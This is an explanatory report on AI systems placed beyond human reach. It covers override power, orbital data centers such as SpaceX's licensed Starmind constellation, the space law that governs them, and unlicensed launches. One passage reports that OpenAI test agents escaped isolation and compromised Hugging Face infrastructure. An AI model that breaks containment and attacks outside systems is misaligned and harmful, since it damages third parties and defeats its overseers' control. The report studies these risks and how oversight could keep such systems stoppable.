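# Private and unilateral deployment of AI systems beyond human reach, and whether to regulate it

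## What it means to place an AI system beyond reach

Most AI systems run on computers that a company owns and keeps at a known location. If such a system starts to do damage, the company can shut it down, and if the company refuses, a court or a government can usually force it to. Placing an AI system beyond reach means running it where no company, court or government can shut it down, for instance on a spacecraft that nobody can recover or across thousands of machines with no common owner. A company, a wealthy individual, a small group or a single state could do this without anyone else's consent, though people everywhere would bear the risk. Whether governments should regulate such acts is a question of AI policy, space law and computer law.

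Speculative Nonfiction's July 2019 blog post *An Existential Risk Comparable to the Singularity* describes an extreme version. In its scenario, researchers know for certain after a breakthrough in computer science that some designs within one type of AI architecture "work", meaning that once switched on they become a general AI that keeps improving itself. Research teams have already tried 13 designs, a tiny fraction of the total, without first consulting other researchers, the public or policymakers. A design has to run until at least 2036 before anyone can tell whether it works, so the researchers load the software and hardware into satellites. After launch the satellites are out of reach, like the car that Elon Musk sent into orbit around the Sun in 2018.

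The post is really an argument about radio messages to other stars, and this weakens its scenario, since a slow program does not need a satellite and the writer gives no good reason for using one. The case is still useful because it combines two features that often occur separately. The researchers act without asking anyone, which people could object to even if the computers sat in a basement. They also give up the ability to reverse their decision 17 years before they could learn whether they need to.

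### Override power and three tests of reach

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, study AI agents that run on blockchains and similar networks. They start by asking who can decisively intervene in a system when necessary. Override power is their term for the practical ability of an identifiable person or body to stop, change or end a running system. A system is beyond reach when nobody holds override power in time to prevent the harm in question.

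Deployment is unilateral when one actor decides alone to put a system into operation, without the consent of others who bear the risk. This is separate from whether the system is beyond reach. A company that opens a chatbot to the public without asking anyone deploys it unilaterally but keeps it within reach, and all the world's states could in principle agree to send a system beyond reach together. The objection to unilateral deployment is about who gets to decide. *Wrestling with METI* (2017), a post on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, discusses that question for both superintelligent computers and messages sent to the stars.

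Whether a system is within reach depends on who can stop it, how quickly, and with what collateral harm. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), also asks what people can stop and at what site. It opens with an example of an ordinary system that was within reach. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One company controlled access to the models, a government could make it act, and the stop took effect quickly. The collateral harm was considerable, since legitimate users lost access too, and Anthropic did not finish restoring it until July 1.

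Speed includes the time people need to notice a problem and decide whether to act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, Perez recounts, and although any of them could have stopped the escalator by pressing a marked button, none did. He died ten days later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the equivalent condition for AI, that people and institutions must recognize a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work.

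A system can be beyond reach even when people are able to switch it off, if doing so would cause serious harm. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly may release heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process controls, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. An AI system that ran a country's power grid might pose a similar problem. If switching it off would cut power to hospitals, its operators may hesitate until it is too late.

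### Four ways of losing reach

An AI system can be beyond reach because it is far away. Space.com's *1 light-day from Earth!* reports that on November 18, 2026, NASA's Voyager 1 probe became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the answer takes another 24. In *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (Strickland, 2025), Voyager's project manager, Suzy Dodd, explained that if she says good morning to the probe at 8 a.m. on a Monday, she hears back at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday. NASA can still send Voyager commands, but they would arrive too late to prevent anything that takes less than a day.

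A system can also be close at hand but beyond reach because it is sealed, like a safe with a time lock that even the bank manager cannot open before the set hour. The computing equivalents include the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change, and the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs by its own code. According to Hu and Rong, nobody can alter or end a smart contract, including the person who deployed it, unless its original design allowed for that. Sealing has limits, since the owner of a sealed processor can still unplug the machine.

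Unplugging one machine does not stop a system that has spread into many copies. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast conversation, discusses the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself onto one internet-connected computer after another and spread much further than its creator intended. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says that people dealt with it easily enough once they understood it, because the internet was a small community and experts ran the equipment. That is no longer true. The AI counterpart is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its learned parameters so that anyone may copy and run it. No one person can reach every copy, although each remains within somebody's reach.

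The remaining case is a legal gap, in which people can get to the machine but no authority is permitted or willing to act. Suppose a firm anchors a platform full of servers on the high seas, registers it in no country, and then goes bankrupt with the servers still running. A coast guard crew could board the platform and cut the cables. But a ship on the high seas is normally under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and this platform has no such state. Each government might doubt that it has the authority to act, or might leave the job to another.

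Perez's study of past incidents suggests that gaps of this sort are common. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those, somebody had a means of stopping it but didn't use it. In the other 632, a means of stopping it was possible but didn't exist. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. The coding found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle.

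Perez's coding rules counted most harms from deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps, and he acknowledges that another reader might call many of them technical. The pattern also reverses for systems that act on their own over many steps. Of the 35 such incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology. A database of past incidents also provides little evidence about AI systems in deep space, because there have not been any. The figures support only the modest conclusion that authorities often fail to stop AI systems they could physically reach.

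The four ways can also combine. An agent might run inside sealed processors on volunteers' machines in dozens of countries and pay its own bills from a digital wallet. Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly such an arrangement resists intervention.

### Placement, autonomy, secrecy and escape

An AI system is autonomous if it works without continuous human direction. This is easily confused with being beyond reach, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone can stop the system. Hu and Rong point out that an AI agent on a company's cloud servers may act quite independently while the cloud provider can still terminate it at will. A simple program that follows rigid rules may have almost no autonomy and yet be very hard to end if it runs on infrastructure that nobody controls. A system's intelligence also doesn't settle whether people can stop it.

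Secrecy is a different problem from being beyond reach. A firm that trains a dangerous model in a hidden data center keeps full power to override it. Outsiders cannot act because they do not know the model exists, but once they find the data center, they can send inspectors or the police. By contrast, announcing the launch publicly would not make the satellites in the thought experiment any easier to recover.

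Deliberate placement also differs from an AI system breaking out on its own, as happened in July 2026. About 1,200 agents from the AI company OpenAI, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking abilities, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in before it knew who was responsible, as Perez recounts. OpenAI did not establish that the attackers were its own agents until four days later.

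Nobody at OpenAI had chosen that outcome, and people still had ways to respond. Perez explains why this is often so. An AI model only produces output, which becomes an action when a conventional program carries it out using an account, password or connection. Whoever controls that program can revoke the password or cut the connection, whatever the model produces. Perez concludes that reliably stopping an agent requires controls outside it that it cannot alter. Deliberate placement matters because people can use it to remove those outside controls, even if the AI system resists nothing. Better containment is therefore the natural response to escape, while placement calls for rules about what people may launch or release.

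### Two hard examples

A satellite carrying an AI system is within reach if its owner has a working command link, the satellite obeys a stop command, and the signal arrives in time to prevent harm. Signal delay is rarely a problem in low orbit, but it can be farther out. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that on November 14, 2026, NASA's team learned that Voyager 1 was no longer returning science or engineering data, although its carrier signal still reached Earth. NASA expected that finding the cause could take weeks or longer. A link like that might be good enough to correct a slow drift in an AI system's behavior, but useless against anything that happens quickly.

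The owner's link also leaves everyone else dependent on the owner, because nobody else can change what runs on board. Other people could jam the satellite's transmissions or refuse to act on them, which may limit the harm. If the owner loses the codes or goes out of business without a successor, the satellite passes beyond reach even though nobody decided to put it there. *Space governance*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists the rules for sending instructions to automated spacecraft after they leave Earth among the questions that deserve early thought.

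The other example is a system whose only off switch is in the hands of an owner who refuses to use it. By the definition, this system is within reach because an identifiable person could stop it. The distinction affects what the people at risk can do next, though it may seem perverse to them. A court can fine or jail the owner, a government can seize the switch, and other states can impose sanctions or negotiate. None of these measures can stop a system that has no off switch. Hu and Rong make the same distinction when they write that an order to terminate may fail "not because of defiance, but because of architectural impossibility."

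The distinction is less clear if the owner is a powerful state or is protected by one. Then no outside authority can compel the owner, and for everyone else the result looks much like a legal gap. The system still seems to be within reach, since the owner might give in to pressure or reconsider. Neither can happen once the owner has died and the switch is lost.

### When control can act, and on whom

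An AI system can be controlled at four points: during training, at release or launch, during operation, and after harm occurs. Prior control covers any check before training, release or launch, such as a license, an inspection or a ban. During training, an authority could limit who may run very large computations. The United States has so far not done this. Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order on AI expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for the development of new models. At release or launch, an authority can hold back a finished system. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in the summer of 2026 at the government's request, though under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements.

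While an AI system is operating, somebody has to have the power to override it and be willing to use that power. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three provide a way to stop a system in operation. One of the three, the EU's AI Act, leaves the stop to the firm that deploys the system and to its human overseer, and no public authority can invoke it. After a system has caused harm, people can only contain the damage, repair it, and punish or charge whoever was responsible.

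No one can control a system beyond reach while it operates, which leaves only checks before deployment and the response after any damage. The threat of punishment is a weak substitute for being able to stop the system. It may deter a company with assets to lose, but it will do less to deter someone who expects the damage to appear decades later, and punishment cannot undo the damage.

The actors differ in what they need. A state with its own rockets and computer chips needs nobody's permission, so only other states can restrain it. A small group needs relatively little hardware, because it can run an open-weight model on networks that accept anyone's programs without approval. A wealthy individual has the money but needs contractors willing to build and launch the system. A company needs engineers, computing power and, for a deployment in space, a launch provider and the licenses its government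 requires.

Launching things into space is also getting cheaper. 80,000 Hours puts the cost per kilogram at roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle and less than $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy, a rocket made by Musk's company SpaceX. At those prices, the cost of launching a 100-kilogram satellite has fallen from about $5 million to under $150,000. Koplow (2024), writing on space law, describes private companies as now the most aggressive and innovative actors in space.

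## The license for a million computing satellites

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that assigns radio frequencies to private users, authorized SpaceX to deploy up to one million satellites that would run AI. The constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, would be by far the largest orbital data center, a term for one or more satellites that carry computer chips to run or train AI models in space. SpaceX would command these computers from the ground and has no plan to put them beyond reach, and the US government could order it to switch them off. But no inspector could visit them, so it matters what the government checked before it agreed.

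### From application to license

SpaceX applied for the license on January 30, 2026. It asked for orbits at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers where solar panels would have sunlight almost all the time, Bloomberg (2026) reported. The satellites would exchange data by laser. According to the FCC's public notice, the laser links would also carry traffic to Starlink, SpaceX's existing network of internet satellites. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* quotes SpaceX's description of the project as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the entire energy output of its star.

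The FCC received more than 1,500 public comments. Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all petitioned it to deny the license. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* lists collisions, failed disposal of old satellites and injuries from falling debris among the objections, and quotes Amazon's view that SpaceX had "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan." The astronomers expected large, bright satellites to spoil observations. SpaceX responded in March 2026 with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, which justified the system by citing surging demand for AI computing. That same month, eight months before the decision, FCC chairman Brendan Carr publicly dismissed Amazon's criticism and suggested that the company focus on its own launches.

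The license is narrower than the request. It allows altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, in six combinations of altitude and orbital tilt. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 25, 2033, a tenth of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). If it misses these deadlines, the authorization lapses, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The license runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working as required.

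Those deadlines are hard to take literally. Going from half a million satellites to a million in two years means deploying about 685 a day. According to Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind*, SpaceX has never put more than 143 payloads on one rocket, and those were small satellites, while each Starmind satellite would measure about 75 meters across. Operators sometimes request more satellites than they mean to launch, so the million is best read as an upper limit. SpaceX asked for 42,000 Starlink satellites and has just over 11,000 in space.

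The license is also narrow because, according to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*, it covers backup radio links, which SpaceX would use in an emergency to track the satellites, receive data on their condition and send them commands. Lasers would handle routine communication, and the FCC doesn't license lasers. The agency's formal authority over a million AI computers therefore comes from a radio channel that SpaceX hopes to use rarely. A company that relied on lasers alone might not need an FCC license, though its satellites would still have to pass the government's payload review before launch.

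The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris below 600 kilometers, but SpaceX must file a further application with a final plan before deploying any satellite above that height. *Astronomers push back as SpaceX wins licence* (2026) reports that the FCC deferred a request to use graveyard orbits above 600 kilometers, where an operator parks dead satellites instead of bringing them down. The height matters because a satellite left at 1,000 kilometers stays up for centuries.

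### What the FCC did not examine

The FCC set aside several objections as outside its authority, including those about the emissions and indirect environmental effects of rocket launches, which it called "outside of the Commission's purview". It took a similar view of optical astronomy. It said that its rules largely do not apply there and that SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation was enough. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that astronomers had wanted a formal requirement in the license.

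The FCC dismissed concerns about satellites burning up in the atmosphere for a different reason, a lack of evidence, calling them "speculative and not supported in the record". Researchers at University College London had estimated that a million satellites could raise emissions from launches and re-entries to roughly 70 to 150 times current levels, but they found that SpaceX's filing lacked the information for a full assessment. Objections may therefore be easier to dismiss as unproven when an applicant supplies little information.

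The reported conditions of the license deal with frequencies, orbits, debris and deadlines. None of them concerns which AI models the satellites may run, who may use them, or whether SpaceX must be able to stop the computing separately from the rest of the satellite. There is no report that the FCC asked about any of this. It would probably have considered such questions outside its authority, judging by another case from 2026. Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to reflect sunlight onto the Earth at night, applied to fly a test satellite with a large mirror. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes how the FCC licensed the satellite's communications and declined to consider the mirror, although the mirror was the whole purpose of the mission, as AI computing is for Starmind.

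The FCC has to find that a license serves the public interest. It approved Starmind partly to help meet the growing demand for AI computing, but the risks of AI do not seem to have come up. In the FCC's defense, Congress has given it no authority over AI. An agency of radio engineers would also be poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, but no other agency has that job either.

Environmental law might have required a broader review, though not of AI. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In July, the legal group Earthjustice asked for one study covering all orbital data centers. Its *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) argued that the study would help the FCC decide whether these projects serve the public interest. The FCC approved Starmind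 without an environmental assessment. Even where the act applies, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, lets agencies leave out the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream, as Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) explains. Rocket exhaust might count as an effect of the license, but a cyberattack by an AI model on board would be much harder to fit under a law about the physical environment.

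### Who answers for a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all states explore and use space freely, and Article II bars them from claiming sovereignty there. In *SATCON2*, a report on satellites and astronomy, Green, Allen and colleagues count 110 states that have ratified the treaty, and note that even those that have not must respect the freedom to use space. Since no state has territory in orbit, international space law assigns responsibility through the satellite itself, mainly under three articles of the treaty.

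Article VI makes a state responsible for what its private companies do in space, though states do not normally answer for everything their citizens do abroad. The United States therefore cannot disclaim Starmind as SpaceX's private business. A state must also give its companies "authorization and continuing supervision", so approving the launch is not enough. But the treaty does not specify what supervision involves, how often a state must check on a satellite, or whether it must know what software is running.

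Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launched the object, paid for or arranged the launch, or provided the territory or facilities. The Liability Convention of 1972 sets one standard for damage on the ground and another for damage in orbit. If a piece of a Starmind satellite fell on a farmhouse in Mexico, the United States would have to pay whether or not anyone had been careless. If the satellite hit a French satellite in orbit, France would have to show that the United States, or people for whom it was responsible, were at fault. Claims pass between governments, so the farmer would normally depend on Mexico to bring the case. States have rarely used the procedure. The best-known claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, in northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and settled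 for 3 million.

These rules are poorly suited to harm done by software. The convention defines damage as death, injury, impairment of health, or loss of or damage to property, and a space object must have caused it. The drafters were thinking of crashes and collisions. If an AI model aboard a satellite broke into a hospital's computers and a patient died, a lawyer could argue that a space object had caused the death, because the computer running the model was part of the satellite. Another could answer that the satellite did nothing physical, and that the same attack from a basement would raise no question of space law. No court has settled this. The claim would be even weaker if an AI system only stole money or spread false information.

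Under Article VIII, the state that registered a space object, called the state of registry, keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. American courts and agencies could deal with a US-registered Starmind satellite much as if it were on American soil, and another state would have no right to board it, move it or switch it off without permission. This helps prevent the gap described earlier for a server platform on the high seas that no country has registered. A company might still look for a state with light rules, as shipowners do with flags, but it would have trouble escaping regulation altogether, because the state that launched the satellite stays liable whoever owns it later.

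Other governments could also cite Article IX, which requires states to act in space with "due regard" for the interests of others. Green and colleagues argue that the United States may owe other countries this regard over light pollution from satellites. Article IX also provides for consultation when an activity might cause harmful interference, but only with other states' activities in space. It would therefore be little help to a government worried about what an orbiting AI system could do to its power grid.

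### The missing American license

The United States carries out its Article VI duty piecemeal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the FCC licenses radio, and the Department of Commerce licenses satellites that take pictures of the Earth. For a long time this covered nearly everything that private companies did in space. Now companies want to repair satellites in orbit, manufacture drugs there or mine asteroids. Lawyers call these "novel space activities", and no agency has clear authority to license the activities themselves. Computing in orbit fits this group imperfectly, since the satellites need a radio license, but no agency has authority over the computing itself.

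In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing Commerce to propose a process for authorizing novel activities. The division of work among agencies was still unsettled in March 2026, when Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* advised operators that other agencies or Congress might step in to clarify the rules for orbital data centers. In November, responding to the Starmind license, the American Astronomical Society referred to "the absence of another licensing agency" that could consider its concerns. An applicant with radio and launch licenses can apparently still go ahead without any agency approving the computing.

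Some members of Congress think the FCC already does too much. On July 22, 2026, the agency unanimously adopted new licensing rules that favor approving any application that meets set criteria. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, had asked the FCC to wait. They objected that space safety rules, such as procedures to avoid collisions, went beyond the agency's job of managing radio frequencies. Carr replied that the FCC may regulate debris because debris threatens communications equipment in space, as Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026) reports.

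That argument would be hard to extend to AI, because a dangerous model does not threaten communications satellites merely by running on one. Congress could assign AI oversight to the FCC, Commerce or a new body, but the choice would matter less than whether the agency had staff who understand AI systems. The FCC has enforced its own rules, for example by fining the startup Swarm in 2018 for launching satellites without permission, but a fine does not remove satellites from orbit.

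### What reach remains

Suppose one Starmind satellite, 550 kilometers up, starts running something harmful. SpaceX can send a stop command over the laser links or, if those fail, over the backup radio. A radio signal covers that distance in about two milliseconds, and even a command relayed through several other satellites arrives in well under a second. As long as either link works, the satellite is about as easy to stop as a server on the ground.

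The link to a satellite can fail while the satellite keeps running. In April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, but kept its transmitter on and drifted past other satellites, whose operators had to take care to avoid interference. Intelsat regained control only in December, after the satellite's battery had run down and its systems had reset. Galaxy 15 only relayed signals, but an orbiting AI system in the same condition could spend those eight months carrying out its last instructions, if its own communications still worked.

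Such failures would not be rare in a very large constellation. Hugh Lewis, a professor at the University of Birmingham who studies debris, told reporters that a failure rate of even 1 percent could leave thousands of derelict satellites every year. Most would be dead, so their computers would be harmless, but they would still be dangerous as debris. Carpineti reports in *FCC Approves Musk's Plan For 1 Million Satellites* that Lewis has also predicted that Starmind's satellites would together have to dodge something every 0.03 seconds. That comes to nearly three million maneuvers a day, far too many for people to direct, so in practice SpaceX would control the constellation through the software that steers it.

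If nobody can command a satellite, it may still be possible to cut it off. An AI model in orbit affects people on the ground only through its communications, which for Starmind would pass through Starlink and its ground stations. A government can close the stations on its own territory and ban Starlink receivers. The satellites would keep computing, however, and could route their data through laser links to ground stations in another country. Isolating the system completely would require the cooperation of either SpaceX or every country with a station. SpaceX is the easier target for a court order, so foreign governments would usually have to work through the US government.

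Restricting the supply of chips is a slower form of control. Satellites in low orbit often last only about five years, radiation damages their electronics, and newer chips make the old ones uneconomic, so an operator has to keep launching replacements. A government that stopped chip sales or refused further launches could make a constellation shrink, but this would take years, which is too slow to stop a system that is already doing damage.

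SpaceX could also bring a satellite down. It told the FCC that the satellites would have engines for avoiding collisions and leaving orbit, and that it would steer re-entries over the oceans. A satellite that has lost its command link or its fuel would come down only through air drag, and how long that takes depends mainly on altitude. Below about 600 kilometers, a dead satellite usually falls within several years. At 800 kilometers it can take a century or more, and above 1,000 kilometers a thousand years or more. Satellites fall faster when solar activity swells the atmosphere, or if they have large panels like Starmind's. At 1,000 kilometers, the computers would fail long before the satellite came down, so natural decay wouldn't limit how long an AI system could run, though it does limit how long the debris remains a danger.

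Computers in orbit are beyond ordinary physical access. On the ground, an inspector can enter a data center, count the chips, read the electricity meter, copy a disk or attach a monitoring device. Police with a warrant can remove the servers, and the power company can cut the supply. A satellite has its own solar power, and nobody can walk up to it. Robotic spacecraft can reach satellites, and one built by Northrop Grumman docked with an aging Intelsat satellite in 2020 to extend its life. But such a visit takes months or years to prepare, deals with one satellite at a time, and requires the consent of the state of registry under Article VIII. Shooting a satellite down is quicker but scatters debris through orbits that other satellites use.

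Inspectors would therefore have to rely on data from the operator. They could examine the hardware before launch, require a tamper-resistant monitor on board, and check its reports afterward. This might work reasonably well if the company cooperated. If it did not, any rule that applies above a given amount of training compute would be hard to enforce, because officials could see the satellites and estimate their power but could not confirm what the chips had computed.

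### Is there a legal vacuum?

Some commentators claim that AI in orbit operates in a legal vacuum, while some lawyers reply that several layers of law already apply. Both sides can cite the same facts, and they seem to disagree partly because they are asking different questions.

The United States is responsible for Starmind under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and has jurisdiction over it under Article VIII. SpaceX has offices, employees and bank accounts on the ground, and it remains subject to American law even when its computers are in orbit. A court could order it to shut down a model. Foreign law can also apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies outside the EU when people inside it use the output of their systems, wherever the computers are.

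The claim of a vacuum is closer to the truth when it comes to whether anyone must check what an orbiting AI system does. The treaty requires supervision without defining it, the FCC does not review the computing, and the Liability Convention deals with physical harm after it has occurred. But the United States does not generally require a license to run a powerful model on the ground either, so moving the computers to orbit does not remove an existing AI inspection.

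Moving a data center into orbit does remove other checks. On the ground, it needs building permits, a grid connection and often large amounts of water, and each of these gives some authority a chance to object. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists avoiding zoning and permit battles among the plan's attractions. In the 2026 midterm elections, American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers, none of which apply in orbit. Few local officials ask about AI safety when they grant a permit, but they know the building exists and the police know where it is.

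Existing law therefore establishes who is responsible, but most of its layers work by putting pressure on the operator. They would be of little use if the operator were bankrupt, had lost control of its satellites or were protected by a powerful government. A useful new rule could require an operator to show before launch that it can stop the computing by two independent routes, to lodge the command codes with the state of registry in case the company fails, and to fit a timer that shuts the computers down if no valid signal arrives for a set period. The timer would address a case like Galaxy 15. All three measures would fit within the supervision that Article VI already requires, so they would not need a new body of space AI law.

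Under a rule of this kind, anyone who stole the lodged codes could seize or disable a constellation, and a timer could shut down useful computers during a long outage on the ground. Those risks seem acceptable for satellites that mainly answer chatbot queries, since the work could move to other computers. They would be harder to accept for a system that people depended on for navigation or air traffic control.

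### How far the technology has come

Small AI computers already work in orbit. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use widely on the ground. Starcloud later reported running one of Google's open-weight models on the chip and training a very small language model on Shakespeare's works. Google announced its Suncatcher project, also in November 2025, and plans to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. The Secure World Foundation, a group that works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies planning orbital data centers, five of them American. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has an application pending at the FCC. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it expected to start deploying its satellites as early as 2028.

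A common doubt about orbital data centers is whether they can be kept cool. They need no cooling water, but space is a vacuum, so no air or water carries heat away, even though space is cold. KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) compares this to a thermos and quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who sees "basic physical limits" to getting rid of the heat. A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it, and hotter surfaces radiate much more. An ideal surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

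New Atlas reports that each satellite would have up to 250 kilowatts of electrical power and 110 square meters of double-sided radiators. Nearly all the electricity used by the chips turns into heat, so if both sides radiate, each square meter of surface must shed about 1,140 watts at full power. An ideal radiator would do this at about 376 kelvin, or 103 degrees Celsius. A real one would have to be hotter, because it radiates somewhat less well and also absorbs heat from the Earth and the Sun. The chips would have to be hotter still for heat to flow from them to the radiators, which would put them around or above the limit for most chips. At half the power, the ideal radiator would be at about 43 degrees, which is comfortable for chips. These figures don't rule the design out, but they suggest that the satellites could not compute at full peak power for long without larger radiators or unusually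 heat-tolerant chips.

Cost is the greater obstacle. Google estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before an orbital data center could compete with one on the ground, and thought this might happen by the mid-2030s. Launching on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy costs several times as much. The company is counting on Starship, a much larger reusable rocket that it is still testing. In a 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, identified heat and collisions as significant challenges. SpaceX warned its investors that orbital data centers rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable. Becker calls the million-satellite plan a fantasy and says it will not happen.

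He may well be right about the million. At full power the satellites would generate 250 gigawatts, about half of average US electricity consumption, and nobody has shown that there is money to launch so much hardware. But most of these doubts concern whether orbital computing can compete with data centers on the ground, and someone who wanted to keep an AI system away from inspectors might not care about that. A single 250-kilowatt satellite could power perhaps 200 of today's leading AI chips, enough to run many copies of a large model. Training a frontier model in a run that drew 100 megawatts would take at least 400 such satellites at full power, with links fast enough to let their chips act as one machine. For some years, anyone who wants a powerful AI system in orbit will probably have to train it first on the ground, where officials can still find the data center.

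## Satellites and cargo launched without permission

SpaceX applied for its license and waited almost ten months for an answer, but licensing does less to restrain people who launch anyway or leave something out of the application. In January 2018, the California startup Swarm Technologies launched four satellites that the FCC had refused to authorize. In February 2019, the Arch Mission Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to store a backup of human knowledge off Earth, sent microscopic animals toward the Moon without telling any authority. Neither case involved AI or caused any known damage, but together they show what launch controls miss and what happens to people who evade them.

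### Swarm's four satellites

Swarm wanted to sell cheap satellite connections for sensors and similar devices. Its SpaceBEE test satellites were each about a quarter the size of a standard cubesat, a small satellite 10 centimeters on a side. The FCC rejected Swarm's application in December 2017 because the Space Surveillance Network, the US military system that tracks objects in orbit, could not reliably follow anything so small, so other operators might get no warning of a collision. Swarm had fitted GPS transmitters and radar reflectors to make the satellites easier to track. According to The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018), the FCC considered them unproven, and the network had no tracking radar at the frequency Swarm had designed the reflectors for.

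The satellites went up on January 12, 2018, as secondary cargo on an Indian rocket. Spaceflight Industries, a broker that sells room on other companies' rockets, arranged the launch and relied on what Swarm told it. Four days before the launch, Swarm had asked the FCC to approve a different group of satellites. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2019), the FCC approved that request in February, unaware that the first four satellites were already in orbit.

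The FCC took nearly eight weeks to react. On March 7 its licensing official Anthony Serafini told Swarm, in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside* (2018), that the agency had suspended the second approval because of an "apparent unauthorized launch". The magazine IEEE Spectrum broke the story two days later. LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects by radar, had followed the satellites automatically before it knew anything was unusual about them. The difficulty was that the agencies that watch orbits and those that issue licenses shared too little information, and The Space Review recommended closer links between them.

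Swarm may have been right that its satellites could be tracked. By December its chief executive, Sara Spangelo, was reporting that both LeoLabs and the military network tracked them consistently. But the FCC had objected that nobody had shown this yet, and by launching anyway Swarm exposed every other operator in nearby orbits to the risk that it was wrong.

Swarm settled in December 2018. In the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), the company admits that it broke the law, agrees to pay $900,000 and accepts a five-year compliance plan. *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* (Henry, 2018) reports that Swarm had to appoint a compliance director, train its staff and, for 36 months, tell the FCC before each launch which rocket, site and launch company it would use. The investigation also found unauthorized radio tests with weather balloons and more than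 a week of illegal communication with the satellites from ground stations in Georgia.

### The tardigrades on Beresheet

Beresheet, a lunar lander belonging to the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon in April 2019. It was carrying the Arch Mission Foundation's "lunar library", a package about the size of a DVD. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the package held thousands of tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for decades in a frozen, dormant state.

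Mission officials had approved the library but did not know about the animals. Nova Spivack, the foundation's co-founder, says in TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* that he and an engineer added them, along with human DNA, a few weeks before the delivery date. He explained that space agencies dislike last-minute changes: "So we just decided to take the risk." Wired first reported the addition of the animals in August 2019. The evidence is largely Spivack's account, which The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* describes as continually changing.

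The FAA reviewed the Beresheet lander because it flew on a SpaceX rocket from Florida. *No Tardigrades Here*, a post on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, discusses the FAA's decision, which the blogger obtained through a records request. SpaceIL had declared its hazardous materials and its plan to land, send back pictures and measure magnetism, but the decision doesn't mention tardigrades.

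It is unclear whether anyone broke a rule. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes guidelines against contaminating other worlds, but TechSpot reports that they do not forbid sending biological material to the Moon. Ground Based Space Matters says that the Outer Space Treaty's clause on harmful contamination is addressed to states, and that Congress has never made it binding on companies.

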